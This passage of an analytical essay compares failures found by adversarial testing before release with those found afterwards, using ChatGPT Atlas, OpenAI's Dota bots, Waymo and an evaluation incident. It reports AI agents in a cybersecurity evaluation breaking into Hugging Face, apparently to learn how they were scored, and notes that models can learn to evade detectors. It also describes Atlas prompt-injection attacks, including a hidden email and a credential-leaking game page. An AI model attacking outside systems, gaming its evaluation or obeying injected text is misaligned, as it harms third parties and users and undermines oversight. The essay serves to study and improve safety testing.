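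An internal detector could also serve as the adversary's score, rewarding it for getting close to a hidden behaviour before the behaviour appears. But if developers then train the model to keep that score low, the model could learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. Anthropic faced a related problem when it added a classifier to its training environments to catch escape attempts, and modified the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

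## Failures found before release and failures found after it

Failures that testing misses may appear after release. Comparing them with a list of the failures the developer found before release could show how much the search missed, but few companies publish such a list. Published dates often show when someone announced a failure, not when they discovered it. The public record is still enough to establish part of the order of events for a web browser, two game-playing bots and a driverless taxi service. It also includes a case in which agents did damage during an evaluation, before any release.

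### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, on 21 October 2025. In agent mode, the model reads pages, clicks and types for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. A successful prompt injection could therefore make it do almost anything the user could, such as forwarding private emails or sending money.

*Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post that OpenAI's chief information security officer wrote just after Atlas launched. Stuckey said that OpenAI had red-teamed extensively before the launch, rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions, and added systems to detect and block attacks. He also called prompt injection an unsolved problem and expected attackers to put a lot of effort into it.

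Outsiders demonstrated attacks within two days. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a web page whose buttons secretly copied a malicious link to the user's clipboard. A user who later pasted it could end up on a site that steals passwords. Other researchers hid a few words in a Google Doc to steer the agent. The browser company Brave also published a warning within hours of the launch, but the flaws it had found were in two competing products, Comet and Fellou. Another flaw had emerged by 27 October. Atlas could mistake malicious input for the user's own instructions, and might then delete the user's files. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025) classes this flaw as an incident.

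Willison found a different kind of fault without attacking anything. Atlas has a "Watch Mode" that should pause the agent if the user leaves a tab showing a sensitive site. When he tried it on GitHub and an online bank, the agent kept working. A search that attacks only the model would have missed this fault because it was in a safeguard around the model.

Two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a security update. A language model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent had found a new class of prompt injections. Like GPT-Red, this attacker could test each draft attack in a simulator before submitting it. It could also read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outsiders, so it expects its own attacker to have a head start. In the published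 example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it.

Outsiders were still finding attacks during this period. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX fooled Atlas and five other AI browsers and plugins by presenting them with a web page as a game that rewarded wrong answers to a puzzle. Once an agent began acting as if the usual rules didn't apply, it copied the user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker. LayerX made the attack public in June 2026. *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞* (文少, 2026) reports that the firm had notified the companies between October 2025 and January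 2026.

| Failure in Atlas | Found by | Discovered | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipboard and document injections | Users and security researchers | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Input mistaken for the user's instructions | Outside researchers | By 27 October 2025 | October 2025 |
| New class of injections | OpenAI's trained attacker | Before the December update, exact date unknown | 22 December 2025 |
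| The game with false rules | LayerX | By January 2026 | June 2026 |

OpenAI says that its attacker used strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports. An outsider could still have found the same strategies first and kept them secret. If OpenAI is right, the attacker found the attacks before anyone was known to have used them, but people had already been using the browser for two months when OpenAI announced the fix.

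The October demonstrations are weak evidence against trained attackers, because OpenAI has not said whether one had searched Atlas for failures before the launch. Wallace and colleagues report that predecessors of GPT-Red contributed to the training of every production model since GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. The version of Atlas that outsiders fooled in October predated GPT-5.2.

The LayerX case is also hard to interpret because the dates don't show whether LayerX reported the flaw before or after the December update, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the trained attacker had missed it or had already found it. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the flaw. Anthropic also tried to fix its Claude browser extension, but LayerX found that the fix didn't work.

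In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security argues that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the fact that text on a web page can direct the agent. This seems too pessimistic about what red-teaming can catch, since OpenAI says its attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. His point about web page text is harder to answer, since OpenAI itself expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be 'solved' for browser agents* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month.

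### OpenAI's Dota 2 bots

Games provide a clearer record of failures because every match has a result. Dota 2 is a battle game usually played by two teams of five. OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot learned by self-play to play a simplified one-on-one version.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes how professionals tested the bot in the days before its public debut. One of them, Pajkatt, beat it by buying an unusual item early, and OpenAI added that item to the bot's training. The bot then beat several leading professionals, winning all ten games against one of them. On 11 August 2017 it beat the well-known player Dendi on stage at the game's world championship.

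At the same event, OpenAI let players try to beat the bot by any means they liked. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit. One took great skill, and another relied on buying items that made the player faster than the bot at the start. The third used the computer-controlled soldiers that each side in Dota sends towards the enemy in a steady stream. Players lured dozens of the bot's soldiers into chasing them around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.

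A copy of the bot had no reason to lead soldiers away from the fighting like this, so self-play probably gave it little or no practice against the trick. The professionals had mostly played as they would against each other, while the people who found the exploits were looking for anything that worked.

OpenAI's later system, OpenAI Five, played five-a-side Dota 2 with a restricted choice of characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its ten months of training, in which it played 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. On 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. Five days later OpenAI opened it to the public, partly to find out whether players could exploit it as they had the earlier bot.

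Over four days, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Some of these teams may have found a trick they could repeat, or they may have been better players. The totals aren't enough to determine which.

The match against OG was unlikely to reveal this, because a system that loses 0.6% of its games has a 98.8% chance of winning any two in a row. The public matches were a much better test, and losing one did no harm. A car maker can't ask the public to look for faults in the same way, because a fault in a car could injure someone.

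### Waymo

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas and tests its software on the road and in simulation. By February 2026, its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver, and the company counted billions more in simulation, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

That month Waymo (2026) introduced a learned world model, a network that generates the camera images and laser readings a car would receive in a given scene. It is adapted from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo says its model can simulate events that are almost impossible to record in large numbers, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant, including some its cars have never met.

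A world model could remove one of the main limits on the adversaries described earlier, which can vary only the settings that a developer thought to include. But generating rare scenes doesn't by itself identify the ones the car handles badly. An adversary could find those by choosing what the world model generates, though Waymo's announcement doesn't establish that the company uses such an adversary.

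The failures that led to California's ban happened in closed freeway construction zones, which are more ordinary than tornadoes. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in the state in November 2025, and by the following June its cars had driven into such zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that some had passed signs saying the ramp was closed. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June to correct the software. It was the company's sixth recall, according to Popa's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026).

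Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

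Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody had been hurt. The department described "recurring incursions" that had continued despite the company's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The department's description fits the dates better, since the November closure came after a recall for the same kind of failure.

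Even so, Waymo's overall crash record is good. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) gives the company's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in similar conditions, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

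A car can have a good crash record and still have a dangerous weakness. If it drives through a work zone and narrowly misses someone, the crash count doesn't change. Most of its miles involve no freeway closures, so a failure confined to closures would barely affect the average. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by a different system from the one now on the road.

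None of this shows that Waymo's simulations missed construction closures. The company may never have simulated closures like these, or the car may have handled simulated closures correctly and then failed at real ones. Engineers may have seen the problem in simulation and believed they had fixed it. As of early December 2026, no known public account established which of these happened.

Waymo had known about the problem behind the November failures since at least May. It needed a fix that worked on new closures as well as those it had already studied, not a better search for the problem. KataGo's defenders had the same difficulty with new versions of an attack they had trained on.

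### Harm during an evaluation

Failures found before release can cause harm, although comparing them with failures found after release assumes they don't. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

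OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

An outside company had already been attacked when this failure was found, although a simple count would list it as found before release and therefore as a success for testing. For agents that can reach other people's computers, the important date is when they could first affect anyone outside the test, which may be long before release. This applies especially to adversarial searches, because they encourage harmful behaviour in order to study it. A developer who runs more of them without secure containment could cause more harm while finding more failures.

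### How long the failures took to surface

The table compares the released systems by how soon outsiders or ordinary use exposed a failure.

| System | Search before release | What surfaced afterwards | Who exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 one-against-one bot | Self-play and matches with professionals | Three kinds of exploit | Players at a public event | Days |
| OpenAI Five | Self-play against current and past versions | 42 losses in 7,257 games | Public teams | Up to four days |
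| ChatGPT Atlas | Red-teaming and training against injections | Prompt injections | Users and security researchers | Up to two days |
| Waymo's California freeway service | Simulation and years of freeway driving | Driving into closed work zones | Cars in service | About six months |

These delays are weak evidence of which developer had searched best. Thousands of people deliberately tried to beat OpenAI Five, and security researchers looked for faults in Atlas as soon as it appeared. Nobody was trying to lead Waymo's cars into a work zone, so the failure appeared only when a car came across one. A system can go for months without a known failure because few people have tested it or because the dangerous situation is uncommon.

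The public record does not show a trained adversary finding a specific failure before release in any of these four cases. The Dota bots began by acting almost at random, so self-play must have removed a huge number of weaknesses, but nobody listed them.

Release is also a less clear boundary for software that the developer keeps updating. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks on all the earlier models in the GPT-5 series. These discoveries came after release for people already using those models, but before release for users of GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

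### What goes unrecorded

Users never encounter a failure that a developer finds and fixes before release, so to outsiders it looks the same as a failure that never existed. A company with an excellent adversary could therefore have the same incident record as a company whose product is easy to make safe.

Companies also choose which discoveries to publish. OpenAI described an attack that its adversary had found and the update that followed, but it had much less reason to list the attacks that outsiders found first. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the new protections had measurably reduced successful injections.

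Outside reports have the opposite bias. A security firm gets far more attention for breaking into a well-known browser than for failing to. If ten firms test a product and one breaks in, the public may hear only about that one. Responsible firms also wait for developers to fix a flaw before announcing it, which is why LayerX's attack became public at least five months after the firm notified the companies.

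Records are more informative when a company can't choose which ones to publish. OpenAI Five's public matches are the best example here, because OpenAI reported the total number of games as well as the losses. Waymo's federal recall report made public a count of its freeway incursions, but to calculate a failure rate, researchers would also need to know how many closures the cars had encountered and how many they had handled correctly.

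### Measuring the share caught early

The dated log proposed at the start, which records an adversary's findings, can stay secret until the developer has fixed the failures. At launch, the developer would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. It could later open the log to an auditor, who would check each new incident or outside report against it.

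This check has its own bias. It underestimates the share of failures the adversary catches, because outsiders cannot find the ones the developer has already fixed. Suppose the version about to be released has 100 distinct failures. The adversary finds 60, and the developer fixes 50 of those. Outsiders later find 20 of the 50 that remain. If all the failures are equally easy to find, about four of those 20 will be in the log, so the check would estimate that the adversary catches 20% of failures, when it actually caught 60%.

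The solution is to have outsiders search a copy of the system from before the fixes, in a closed environment. Of the 20 failures they found there, about 12 would be in the log, and 12/20 gives the correct share of 60%. The same figures give an estimate of the total number of failures:

total ≈ (found by the adversary × found by outsiders) / found by both = (60 × 20) / 12 = 100

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two searches are independent. If the adversary and the outsiders tend to find the same easy failures, the overlap will be too large, and the method will overestimate the share the adversary caught. The outsiders should therefore use different methods from the adversary, and preferably not know what it found. Planting failures would remove the need to estimate a total, but planted failures may be easier to find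 than natural ones.

The auditor would also have to agree in advance on what counts as the same failure. Almost any email attack on Atlas would count as already known if the log has a single entry for "prompt injection in an email", but almost none would if each wording has its own entry. One reasonable test is whether the fix for the logged failure also stops the new one.

For each failure, the log should record the software version, when it was first found, when it first affected someone, and whether the developer had already tried to fix it. The last entry would distinguish cases like the November closure, where the company knew of the problem, from cases where the search had found nothing.

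These records would measure how many failures the adversary found, but determining whether it made the released system safer would require a trial. A developer could train two versions of a model from the same starting point with the same computing power, one against a learning adversary and the other on a fixed set of attacks. Outside testers would then attack both versions with equal budgets, without knowing which was which.

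Such a trial needs a great deal of testing when failures arise by chance. Suppose one version fails once in 100,000 episodes and the other fails half as often. Testers would need to see about 70 failures across both versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, so they would have to run each version for roughly 4.5 million episodes. Developers could do that with a language model or a simulated car, but on real roads they would have to rely on more frequent signs of trouble, such as how often a safety driver has to take over near a closure.
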